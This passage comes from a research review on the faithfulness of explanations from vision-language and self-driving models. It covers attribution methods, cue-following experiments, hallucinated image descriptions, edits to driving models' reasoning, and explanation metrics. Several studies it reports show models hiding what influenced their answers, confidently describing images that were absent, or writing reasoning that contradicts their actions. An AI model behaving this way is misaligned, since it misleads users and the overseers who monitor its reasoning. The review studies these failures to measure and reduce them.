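The contributions of text and video add up to 0.50, the total gain over having neither input. Text's share is three-quarters of that gain, although removing the video would still lower the model's accuracy by 15 points.

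With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added. Sixteen frames and 40 words have 2⁵⁶ possible combinations, about 72 quadrillion, so researchers have to use a sample. They usually measure each input's effect on the probability or score of the model's output, because an input can strongly influence a wrong answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank used this method when they compared answers with explanations. They added up the sizes of the credits, ignoring whether an input raised or lowered the probability, and calculated text's share of the total. The table gives this share, in per cent, for 100 questions about everyday photographs, and the rest belongs to the image.

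| | Answer | Explanation after the answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 63 | 61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral | 97 | 69 | 71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | 89 | 84 | 83 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 83 | 83 |

Text outweighed the image in every task they tested, including explanations, although the image counted for more there than in the other tasks. They ask why a model that can answer with so little use of the image would then use it to explain the answer.

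The shift was 28 points for LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral but only 2 for mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four models and the only one trained on long videos. mPLUG-Owl3 was also the most self-consistent, meaning that much the same parts of the input influenced its answers and its explanations. The mismatch may therefore have been partly a weakness of models from 2023 and early 2024. Most of the models were less self-consistent than the text-only models that Parcalabescu and Frank had tested earlier.

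A large share for text also doesn't mean that a model ignored the picture. Suppose the answer to "What colour is the light?" depends equally on the word "colour", the word "light" and the one patch that shows the lamp, and the model can only guess if any one of them is missing. Each gets a third of the credit, so text has a share of 67% even though the model needed the picture to answer.

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) extended the method to video, with whole frames and words as the units. They tested six models on 50 or 60 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets, none of them about driving. Video's share in VideoLLaMA 2 ranged from 11% to 23%. Blacking out the video lowered the model's accuracy from 56% to 38% on one dataset and from 62% to 39% on another, but made no difference on the other two, where it had scored only 27% and 28%.

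The answer options had more influence than either the video or the question. When Pollard and Wray hid the question, VideoLLaMA 2's accuracy on one dataset rose slightly, apparently because it could match the options to the video without knowing the question. When they added more wrong options, the frames gained influence. The relative influence of text and video thus depends heavily on the test's format. A passenger who asks why the car braked gives no answer options, so these percentages can't be applied to her question.

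### Influences that models leave out

Text-only models were the first to fail a simple test of whether models disclose the reasons for their answers. Researchers add a cue to the question, such as a remark that the answer is probably B, and check whether it changes the model's answer and whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) recounts that such cues could change the answers without appearing in the written reasoning. Those models are now very old, but *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer models trained to reason at length don't always disclose their reasons either.

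Sánchez Villegas and colleagues brought the test to images. They used maths problems in which the whole question was inside the picture, so the misleading cue was the only text about the problem. One cue was that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer was B. They tested four Qwen models on problems that each model usually solved without a cue, and measured

effect of cue = P(suggested answer | cue) − P(suggested answer | no cue)

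If a model chose B in one of ten attempts without the cue and in six of ten with it, the effect would be 0.5. All the cues except one disguised as a line of debugging output consistently pulled the models away from the answer in the picture. The cue citing a professor had more influence than the one in which a user only thought the answer was B, as in earlier studies of text-only models.

Another model then read the reasoning and judged what had influenced the answer. The two models trained to reason at length mentioned the cue more often than the two ordinary models, but a judge that didn't know about the cue could mistake their long, coherent reasoning for a careful reading of the diagram. The ordinary models' shorter reasoning contradicted the picture in ways that revealed the cue's influence. A fluent explanation can therefore make it harder to notice that a model followed the text.

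A passenger may accidentally supply such a cue by asking, "Did we stop because of that cyclist?" If the model agrees and describes the cyclist in detail, it may be basing the description more on her question than on the frames. The experiment used diagrams and deliberately wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in a car.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

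Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, went further and left out the images. They wrote 200 questions that referred to a picture, in 20 categories from chest X-rays to street scenes, and sent them to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without warning that the picture was missing. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. The figure rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the questions came with the kind of extra instructions that test designers often add. Some descriptions included specific car number plates.

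Four leading models also took six standard tests without the images, and on average kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. Two of the six were video tests. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests they tried, which suggests that guessing alone doesn't explain the result. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that proceeds as if it had an image relies on patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. They haven't identified the mechanism, and they don't claim that models never use images.

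In another experiment, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters was trained on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It scored higher on new questions than the leading vision-language models, and beat the radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A convincing description of a picture is therefore not even evidence that the model that wrote it can process pictures.

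A text model can presumably invent the contents of a missing document too, but the person who forgot to attach it can soon work out what went wrong. A passenger can't tell whether the camera images reached the model. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that lowered the rate of invented answers from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models, though it also led to some refusals when the image was fine. The method eliminated errors on blank images, and the remaining errors involved incorrect images of the expected kind. In a car, the equivalent might be a frozen camera that keeps sending an old view of the street.

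### What text explanations can predict

The evidence on text-only models isn't all negative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests with misleading cues become uninformative as models get harder to mislead. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer to predict what the model will do in a similar case. In their test, a second model sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts its answer to a slightly different question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

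gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about patients, employees and customers, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues also swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These were slightly less useful, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. Still, the other models' explanations provided most of the benefit. This is mildly encouraging for using a separate model to explain someone else's driving, but the models in this test had all the facts on which the first model had based its decision, and a model commenting on dashcam video doesn't have all the facts behind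 the driver's decisions.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one example, a driving dilemma in text, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Explanations were least useful on these moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes.

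*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect for two models. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most common answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the explanations. Randomness therefore explains some, but less than half, of the explanations' shortfall from 100%.

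The test would be difficult to transfer to video. Mayne and colleagues could give the predicting model every fact about a patient. If the predicting model had to predict answers about a driving clip without seeing it, an explanation that mentioned a red light would help just by describing the scene, even if the light had not influenced the first model. Showing the predicting model the clip would avoid this problem, but that model might then misread the clip.

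### The same fact as a picture and as text

A direct comparison has to hold the facts constant and change only their form. Lyu, Shi and Wang did this in *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) with ten open models that reason before they answer. They inserted a false statement at the start of a model's reasoning, for example that a black cap was red, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. In one version the model had the photograph, and in the other it had a written description that included the true colour among other details. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions without the false statement.

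The models overcame the false statement in 50% of cases on average when given the photograph and in 86% when given the description. Qwen3.5-9B went from 40% to 95%, and only one of the ten models did worse with text. The gap was much smaller for charts (69% and 79%) and for maths problems (78% and 87%). Lyu and colleagues suggest that a false number in a chart clashes with the printed evidence, while a red cap is as believable as a black one. Most false claims about traffic are similarly believable.

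The models hadn't simply stopped using the photograph, since their attention to it (the weight their internal calculations gave it) was nearly as high when they accepted the false statement as when they rejected it. They had even more trouble rejecting a false statement that began "Looking at the image". The written version was easier in one respect, because somebody had already recognised the cap and put its colour into words, so the model only had to compare two sentences. A model that explains video has to recognise and describe what it sees itself.

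Explanations from both text-only and video-language models can be unfaithful, omitting what influenced the model's output or giving a plausible reason after the fact. Video mainly makes the facts harder to get right and to check, for both the model and the passenger. It also lacks natural units, such as words, that researchers could remove to test what influenced the output.

The size of the difference in traffic remains uncertain because none of these comparisons between pictures and text used driving video. DriveBench's black images can't measure it either, since they removed the facts instead of putting them into words. A suitable experiment would give a model either a clip or an accurate written account of it, ask why the car braked, and then change the same fact in both. If the explanations changed with the account but not with the clip, the fault would lie in getting from frames to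 words. If they changed with neither, better vision alone would not fix them.

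## Experiments on models that both drive and explain

Editing a video, or a written account of it, can show whether an explanation depends on a particular fact, but not whether the explanation affected what the car did. Researchers can test this with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which writes out its reasoning before it produces a path for the car. They edit the reasoning and check whether the path changes. Two teams did this with the same NVIDIA model in 2026 and reached conclusions that seem at first to contradict each other.

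### How the text can reach the path

In AutoVLA, one language model produces both its written reasoning and the car's movements. After the reasoning, it outputs tokens that stand for short pieces of movement from a fixed list. Each movement token depends on all the text before it, just as each word does.

ORION answers three questions in turn: what the scene looks like, which objects matter, and what the car should do. The language model then runs a fourth time on the images and all three answers, and condenses the result into an internal vector. A separate planner generates the path from that vector, so it does not receive the text of the answers.

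Alpamayo writes a single sentence, for example that it is slowing for a speed bump. *Alpamayo-R1* explains that a second, smaller network then generates the path. This network starts from random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them in about ten steps. At each step it can draw on the vectors that the language model stored while processing the images, the car's recent motion and the sentence. It has equal access to the vectors for the images and for the sentence, and nothing forces it to use those for the sentence.

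### Measuring the effect of an edit

The usual measure of the distance between two paths is average displacement error (ADE). If each path has H waypoints, and wₖ and w′ₖ are the k-th waypoints of the two paths, then

ADE = (1/H) Σₖ ‖wₖ − w′ₖ‖

If two paths start together and drift apart steadily until they are 3 metres apart, their ADE is about 1.5 metres. Engineers normally compare a model's path with a recorded drive, so a high ADE means bad driving. Here, Manalu and colleagues compare two paths from the same model, one before and one after an intervention, so a high ADE means only that the intervention moved the path a long way, for better or worse.

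In the basic test, the researchers run the model and save its reasoning and path. They then replace the reasoning and keep everything else the same, including the images, the car's recent motion and the random starting values. Finally, they have the model compute the path again.

The test needs controls, because the path might move for reasons unrelated to what the new text means. One control is to put the model's own text back in by the same procedure. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLADriveBench*. Alpamayo's path did not move, and ORION's moved by less than 2 millimetres, so the procedure itself was not distorting the results.

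The model might also react to any change of wording, which this control can't detect. Manalu and colleagues therefore had another language model paraphrase the reasoning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of edit = ADE(edited, original) − ADE(paraphrased, original)

If changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" moves the path by 0.8 metres, and a rewording that keeps the meaning moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the change in meaning is 0.5 metres.

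### ORION's words matched its driving but did not steer it

In a study published in June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each scene had one important feature, such as a pedestrian or a red light. The researchers first checked whether the models' words matched their driving. They labelled both the stated action and the speed the model commanded as accelerating, holding speed or slowing down, using more than one label where the meaning was ambiguous. The two counted as a match if they shared at least one label.

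ORION did best, with matches in 74% to 100% of cases depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5 ranged from 13% to 100%, with its lowest score on the approach to a stopped car. Some of the mismatches occurred because the Alpamayo models braked early and were already moving very slowly well before the obstacle, while their text still gave braking as the action.

The researchers then put ORION on an empty street with a green light. They took a text it had written before braking on its own and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds in 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. The same text with its words shuffled into nonsense shortened the distance in 81.4% of steps, by 0.429 metres. The text with every word replaced by "depicts", which appears in all of ORION's descriptions of this street, shortened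 it in 90.4% of steps, by 0.846 metres.

The original text didn't even call for braking. It described a clear road and recommended keeping the same speed.

The table shows results from a larger set of runs on the same street. The middle column gives the change in planned travel over three seconds, and the last column gives the average speed when ORION drove with the inserted text.

| Inserted text | Change in planned travel (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
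|---|---|---|
| ORION's own text | 0.000 | 6.45 |
| Text from before it braked | −0.426 | 5.43 |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.417 | 5.41 |
| Pedestrian in the lane, stop | +0.187 | 8.17 |
| Red light, stop | +0.220 | 8.18 |
| Clear road, accelerate | +0.172 | 6.35 |
| "depicts" 3 times per answer | +0.232 | 8.18 |
| "depicts" 150 times per answer | −3.716 | 3.53 |

ORION drove faster when its text was an instruction to stop for a pedestrian. Text length may explain part of this, since the pedestrian text was shorter than ORION's usual output and very short strings of "depicts" had a similar effect. But length can't explain everything, because the text about accelerating lengthened the planned path even though it was about as long as the text from before ORION braked.

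Nguyen and colleagues call ORION's reasoning "epiphenomenal" (a by-product that does not cause the action). That is true of the reasoning's meaning, but the text as a whole could shorten the planned path by several metres. The words and the driving probably matched closely because both depended on the same images. Tang and colleagues warned of this risk in descriptive reasoning, and they use ORION as their example of that approach.

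ORION's text was also often wrong. In scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, between 50% and 72% of its outputs, depending on the distance, mentioned things that weren't there. Of 126 outputs the researchers checked by hand, 14.3% contradicted themselves, compared with fewer than 0.2% for Alpamayo.

### Alpamayo 1.5 responded to an imaginary pedestrian

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On the same empty street, a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian in the lane shortened the distance the model planned to travel in two seconds by 0.346 metres. A sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 0.391 metres, and one about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.083 metres. The researchers found the same pattern on a second route.

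These changes are small. A shortfall of 0.346 metres after two seconds corresponds to extra braking of 2 × 0.346 / 2² = 0.17 m/s², far gentler than an ordinary stop. But the effect built up when the researchers inserted the sentence at every step and let the model drive. After 5.9 seconds, the pedestrian sentence had left the car 14.9 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, and the stationary-car sentence had left it 20.1 metres behind. Constant braking of 0.17 m/s² would have put it only 3 metres behind. The gap may have grown faster because the model also receives the car's recent motion, so slowing down at one moment could make it more likely to slow down at the next.

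On the second route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials because its reasoning included nonexistent obstacles, such as speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with the sentence about accelerating, the model finished the route every time. The nonexistent obstacles were apparently part of what stopped the car. If so, the original explanations were at least partly faithful, even though they were false about the road.

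The team also tried the reverse, placing an obstacle in the simulated street and inserting text that repeatedly stated the road was clear. The car always stopped without the inserted text. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but still stopped for a stationary car every time.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override the images when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when it is large and obvious. Four trials per condition are too few to show whether the results differ between the two pedestrian positions. The difference between the pedestrians and the stationary car is clearer, but the researchers did not vary size, distance and contrast separately, so it is uncertain which of these mattered.

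The result also shows a drawback of faithfulness. If the reasoning controls the car, a mistake in it can cause a crash. ORION's path was safe from misleading statements about pedestrians only because the path did not respond to what the statements meant.

### Edited reasoning on real footage

Manalu and colleagues, at KAIST in South Korea, used recordings of real driving instead of a simulator. They tested ORION and AutoVLA on 799 scenes from DriveLM. They also tested AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models on 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, an NVIDIA dataset.

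They edited the text in five ways. Two removed the content, either by deleting the text or by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three changed the decision by having a language model rewrite it (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), negating it with a fixed template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene.

The table shows how far each edit moved the path, measured as ADE in metres after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. The last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

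| | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | Another scene's decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
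| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to the removal of their text than to a change in its meaning. For ORION, a rewritten decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only to rewriting. Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model that responded substantially to all three changes of decision, but its largest response was only 19.46% of the effect of blanking its cameras.

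This percentage does not mean that the text determines a fifth of the driving, because blanking the cameras removes all the model's information about the street, while an edit may only change a nudge from left to right. If each nudge is half a metre, even a model that followed the text perfectly would move its path by no more than one metre. It would be better to compare the measured shift with the shift needed to carry out the new decision.

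Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path only 0.005 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which may be the more informative result. The model apparently chooses roughly the same path without the text, although text that states a different decision could change the path. So if Alpamayo 1.5 writes that it is braking for a pedestrian, it might have braked just as hard without writing anything.

### Left, right and erased objects

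Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' paths matched their unedited reasoning. In scenes where the reasoning stated a move to the left or right, they compared that direction with the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its reasoning in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both about what would be expected by chance.

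These scores may underrate Alpamayo. Many of its sentences describe nudges, which *Alpamayo-R1* defines as temporary shifts to get past an obstacle. A car that moves right around a parked van and returns to the middle of its lane can easily end up slightly left of where it started, and probably will if the road bends left. This might be why the median endpoints of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only 0.01 metres apart. For AutoVLA on DriveLM they were 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that many of its statements were about turns. The largest sideways movement relative to the lane would be a better test of nudges.

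AutoVLA's high score may also make its explanations look more trustworthy than they are. The model receives driving instructions as input, so when it is told to turn left, its words and its path can each follow the instruction independently. This would explain why the two match so well even though editing the decision has so little effect. ORION showed the same combination in the simulator. In both studies, the models whose words best matched their driving were among those that responded least to the meaning of the words.

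The researchers then used an image editor to erase the object that each model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. They erased 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, then had the models write new reasoning and plan new paths.

The new reasoning consistently left out the erased object. This is good evidence of visual grounding, and stronger than what DriveBench found for models that described hazards in black images. But the path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a truck on the left. After the truck was erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet the path stayed roughly the same.

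Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The problem in this case is that the text announced the opposite manoeuvre. An unchanged path alone is not always a mistake, because a car may have a second reason to slow down or keep to one side.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning "strongly causal", while Manalu and colleagues describe reasoning and driving as weakly coupled. Their results are more compatible than their conclusions.

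The two studies looked at different parts of driving. Nguyen and colleagues tested speed by measuring how far the car travelled. The worst result for Alpamayo 1.5 in the KAIST study concerns left and right. A model may well slow the car when its text mentions a pedestrian, even if the text has little effect on which side the car passes.

CARLA's simulated streets also look different from anything in Alpamayo's training, which used real footage. Nguyen and colleagues say this probably weakened the influence of the images and strengthened that of the text. They therefore treat the size of their effects as an upper limit, but expect the direction to hold on real roads.

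A rough calculation puts the two results on the same scale. If the extra braking of 0.17 m/s² in the simulator continued for all 6.4 seconds of Alpamayo's path, the ADE would be

½ × 0.173 × 6.4² / 3 ≈ 1.2 metres

The largest effect on real footage was 0.639 metres, about half the effect in the simulator. This ratio is approximate because the edits differed and braking may not be constant. Still, we would expect a smaller effect on familiar images if the simulator had exaggerated it. The findings appear to conflict largely because one team tested whether the effect was reliably different from zero, while the other compared it with the effect of losing all the cameras.

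The studies also agree that ORION's path depends very little on what its text means, and that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning more consistently than Alpamayo-R1. In the simulator, the pedestrian sentence shortened Alpamayo-R1's planned travel by only 0.043 metres.

### What changed between the Alpamayo versions

This improvement may come from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards outputs for scoring well. Alpamayo 1.5 had this training, and the rewards can include one for agreement between the model's words and its path. But the two studies disagree on what else changed. Nguyen and colleagues write that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, while Manalu and colleagues write that the versions differ only in the reinforcement learning.

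NVIDIA's documents don't fully support either account. *LLM Info* (2026) lists the same training data for both versions, 80,000 hours of driving and 3 million reasoning texts, but different underlying models, Cosmos-Reason and Cosmos-Reason2. The model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), confirms that version 1.5 uses Cosmos-Reason2. *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) attributes some improvements to reinforcement learning, but because the versions differ in both underlying model and reinforcement learning, comparing them can't separate the two effects.

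*Alpamayo-R1* includes a controlled comparison of training rewards on a small version of its model, with 0.5 billion parameters. A program translated each path the model planned into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and compared them with the behaviour stated in the model's text. The model earned a reward of 1 if the two agreed on both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. Rewarding only good reasoning lowered the average agreement from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding the reward for agreement raised it to 0.85 and also brought the paths closer to the recorded drives, reducing the average displacement error (ADE) from 2.12 to 1.92 metres.

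Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model's text match its path. This match does not show that the path depends on the text, because a model could earn the same reward by learning to describe a path it would have chosen anyway. Testing for dependence would require editing the text of two models that differ only in this reward and comparing how much their paths change.

Neither team tested NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters, including the network that generates the path. It was also trained with reinforcement learning, but it is larger and uses a newer language model, so it may not behave like Alpamayo 1.5.

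### Models that drove as well without reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) had earlier raised the possibility, in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, that the reasoning contributes nothing. They built a set of about 50,000 driving examples with written reasoning, then trained their own versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with different parts missing, instead of testing finished driving models. The full version received camera images and a text with the car's speed, recent positions and route.

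The table shows scores out of 100 for planning three seconds ahead. The open-loop test compares the planned path with a recorded drive, while in the closed-loop test the model drives in simulation.

| | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Images and driving data, with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and driving data, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Driving data only, no images or reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
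| Images only, with reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 |

A model that had no view of the road and wrote no reasoning drove as well as the full version. Song and colleagues propose that current training produces reasoning as a by-product, while the planned path comes mainly from shortcuts in the driving data. They call this the "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis".

They also replaced the decision in the finished full version's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and it still scored 92.39 and 92.17. This test does edit a fixed model's reasoning, although Manalu and colleagues criticise the study for not doing so. In another experiment, they mirrored the car's recent sideways movement in the driving data but left the images unchanged. In every output they inspected, the model wrote correct reasons for turning one way but planned a path the other way.

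The mirrored drives are the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because the text and the path contradict each other. The scores are weaker evidence, because a new decision can change the path without changing the score much. The blind model's success may be better evidence about the test than about reasoning, since most cars carry on much as before for the next three seconds. The low score without driving data was partly unavoidable, because still images don't show how fast the car is going.

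The hypothesis describes these models and ORION well, but it does not hold for driving models in general, because Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its text. Reasoning may also matter mainly in rare situations, and an average score would hide that effect.

### Training a model to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues (July 2026) first asked whether better driving comes with better reasoning. They compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' written reasoning differed in substance and whether each text fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the recorded drive.

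Better text was only weakly linked to better steering. Steering improved most reliably when the later text was better, but the later version often planned a better path even when both texts misdescribed the scene or the earlier text was better. Many of the improvements therefore came from something that the text did not reflect. The review doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because it relied on one person's judgement and some of the groups were small.

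The team then tried to train for faithfulness directly. They divided the model's output into a scene description, a justification, a decision and a path, and defined five checks:

1. The description fits the images.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The decision follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the decision.
5. The path also fits the justification.

If R₁ to R₅ are each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the overall result is

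consistency = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

Failing any one of the five checks makes the product zero. If the checks are perfectly accurate, a faithful model must pass all five, because the researchers proved that faithfulness requires consistency. In a faithful model, any influence the images have on the path must pass through every written step, so a contradiction at any point would interrupt it.

Passing is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could choose its path first and then write a description, a justification and a decision to match it.

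Checking every output by hand would be impractical, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label examples and trained a small model, Pinocchio, to imitate its judgements. They then rewarded a driving model both for staying close to the recorded drives and for passing Pinocchio's checks. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country that was not in the training data, 61.4% of its outputs passed all five checks, compared with 57.5% for a model rewarded for reasoning that matched expert reasoning and 43.4% for one rewarded only for its path. The researchers report these gains as 4% and 18%, but they are percentage points. The model rewarded for passing Pinocchio's checks drove slightly worse than the one rewarded only for its path, with an ADE of 4.32 metres compared with 4.17.

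Gemini also judged the final results, so part of the gain may come from learning Gemini's standards. In a sample of 100 outputs, its judgments matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. The new model did best on the two checks that compare the explanation with the car's path, but its descriptions fitted the images in only 69.2% of cases, compared with 76.9% for the model trained to match expert reasoning.

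Foutter and colleagues added hazards, such as a falling cyclist or a fire, to images of 66 driving scenes. Gemini then judged whether the model's reasoning and path both responded to the hazard and whether the two agreed. Their model succeeded in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6% (about three). The difference is about two scenes, though the researchers describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement. In one failure, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to the cyclist, then steered without slowing down. The researchers did not edit their trained model's reasoning to see whether its path followed.

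## How metrics, model judges and people rate explanations

Foutter and colleagues used Gemini both to label their checker's training examples and to grade the final results. Many studies use models in similar ways because reading thousands of explanations by hand is slow. Researchers can instead count the words an explanation shares with a reference text, or ask people to rate it. These three methods can rank the same explanations differently, and an unfaithful explanation can score high on any of them.

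### Counting shared words

The oldest measures compare short runs of words. BLEU measures precision, the share of the runs in a model's text that also occur in the reference. ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference that also occurs in the model's text. CIDEr gives less weight to words that are common throughout a collection of texts. BLEU-4 combines the precision p for runs of one, two, three and four words. For two texts of equal length, it is

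BLEU-4 = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose the reference is "The light has turned green, so the car is turning left", and a model writes "The light has turned green, so the car is turning right". The model's text shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference, 9 of its 10 pairs, 8 of its 9 triples and 7 of its 8 runs of four. Its score is

(10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8)^(1/4) = (7/11)^(1/4) ≈ 0.89

The highest possible score is 1, so an explanation that gets the direction of the turn wrong receives a nearly perfect score. Another model might output "It is making a left turn because the signal changed to green". This is correct, but it shares no two consecutive words with the reference, so its BLEU-4 score is zero. CIDEr probably wouldn't help much, because it gives little weight to words that are common in descriptions of driving, such as "left" and "right".

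The problem also affects comparisons between real models. *UniDrive* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on describing the main hazard in two-second driving clips and drawing a box around it. Video-LLaMA scored higher than Shikra on BLEU-4 (53.9 versus 49.8 out of 100) but was worse at locating the hazard. Its boxes overlapped the reference boxes by 42.8% on average, compared with 50.3% for Shikra's.

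### Judges that read only text

A model judge can recognise that "making a left turn" and "turning left" mean the same thing. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a judge for driving, developed at Wayve. Its benchmark has 500 questions about 100 short clips, with two human answers to each question. Lingo-Judge is a small text classifier that takes the question, a human answer and a model's answer, and estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct. It does this for both human answers and keeps the higher estimate.

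Marcu and colleagues had people rate the answers of 17 models and compared each model's average rating with its average score on several measures. The table shows the rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure ranks the models in the same order as people do. It also shows how often each judge was right about a single answer and how long a full evaluation took.

| | Rank correlation with people | Right about single answers | Time in seconds |
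|---|---|---|---|
| Lingo-Judge | 0.950 | 95.0% | 10.5 |
| GPT-4 | 0.941 | 90.6% | 812.4 |
| GPT-4, reasoning before grading | 0.932 | 91.2% | 3,016.0 |
| METEOR (word overlap) | 0.876 | – | 8.0 |
| CIDEr | 0.853 | – | 0.2 |
| BLEU | 0.835 | – | 0.1 |

Even BLEU has a correlation of 0.835, although it can give almost full marks to an answer that names the wrong turn. Errors on single answers partly cancel out when scores are averaged over hundreds of answers, and weak models tend both to be wrong more often and to write less like the reference. The correlations are therefore useful for choosing between models but are weak evidence that a measure can judge a single explanation. Lingo-Judge's 95% accuracy is more relevant to that, and means it misjudges about one answer in twenty. It may do worse on new questions, because it was trained on answers to the benchmark's own questions.

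Lingo-Judge also has no access to the video. If a car braked for a cyclist and a pothole, but both human answers mention only the cyclist, the judge cannot confirm an answer that mentions the pothole.

*Robusto-2* (Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason for caution about model judges. The researchers had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model decide whether pairs of answers to driving questions agreed, and compared its judgments with a person's on 73 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39 for whether two answers were comparable and 0.58 for how far the answers agreed.

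The judge may also have been biased towards models from its own family, Qwen. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average agreement between people and ten vision-language models was 0.218, but it fell to −0.004 when the researchers left out two Qwen models. If each model counts about equally, those two must have averaged about 1.1, compared with 0.36 for the two Gemini models. Cespedes and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias, although the Qwen models might really have answered more like people. Repeating the scoring with a judge from a different family could show which explanation is right.

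A judge can also reward a convincing invention, as DriveBench's did when it gave GPT-4o's explanations higher marks without images than with them.

### What 25 drivers preferred

People can watch the clip, so their ratings avoid some of these problems. Gao and colleagues ran a user study of UniDrive, their own model, which combines five low-resolution frames with a high-resolution version of the last one. They recruited 25 licensed drivers, aged 20 to 32, on campus and showed them 30 difficult scenes. For each scene, the drivers saw explanations from UniDrive and Video-LLaMA side by side in random order and chose between them on three criteria.

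| | Chose UniDrive | Chose Video-LLaMA | No preference |
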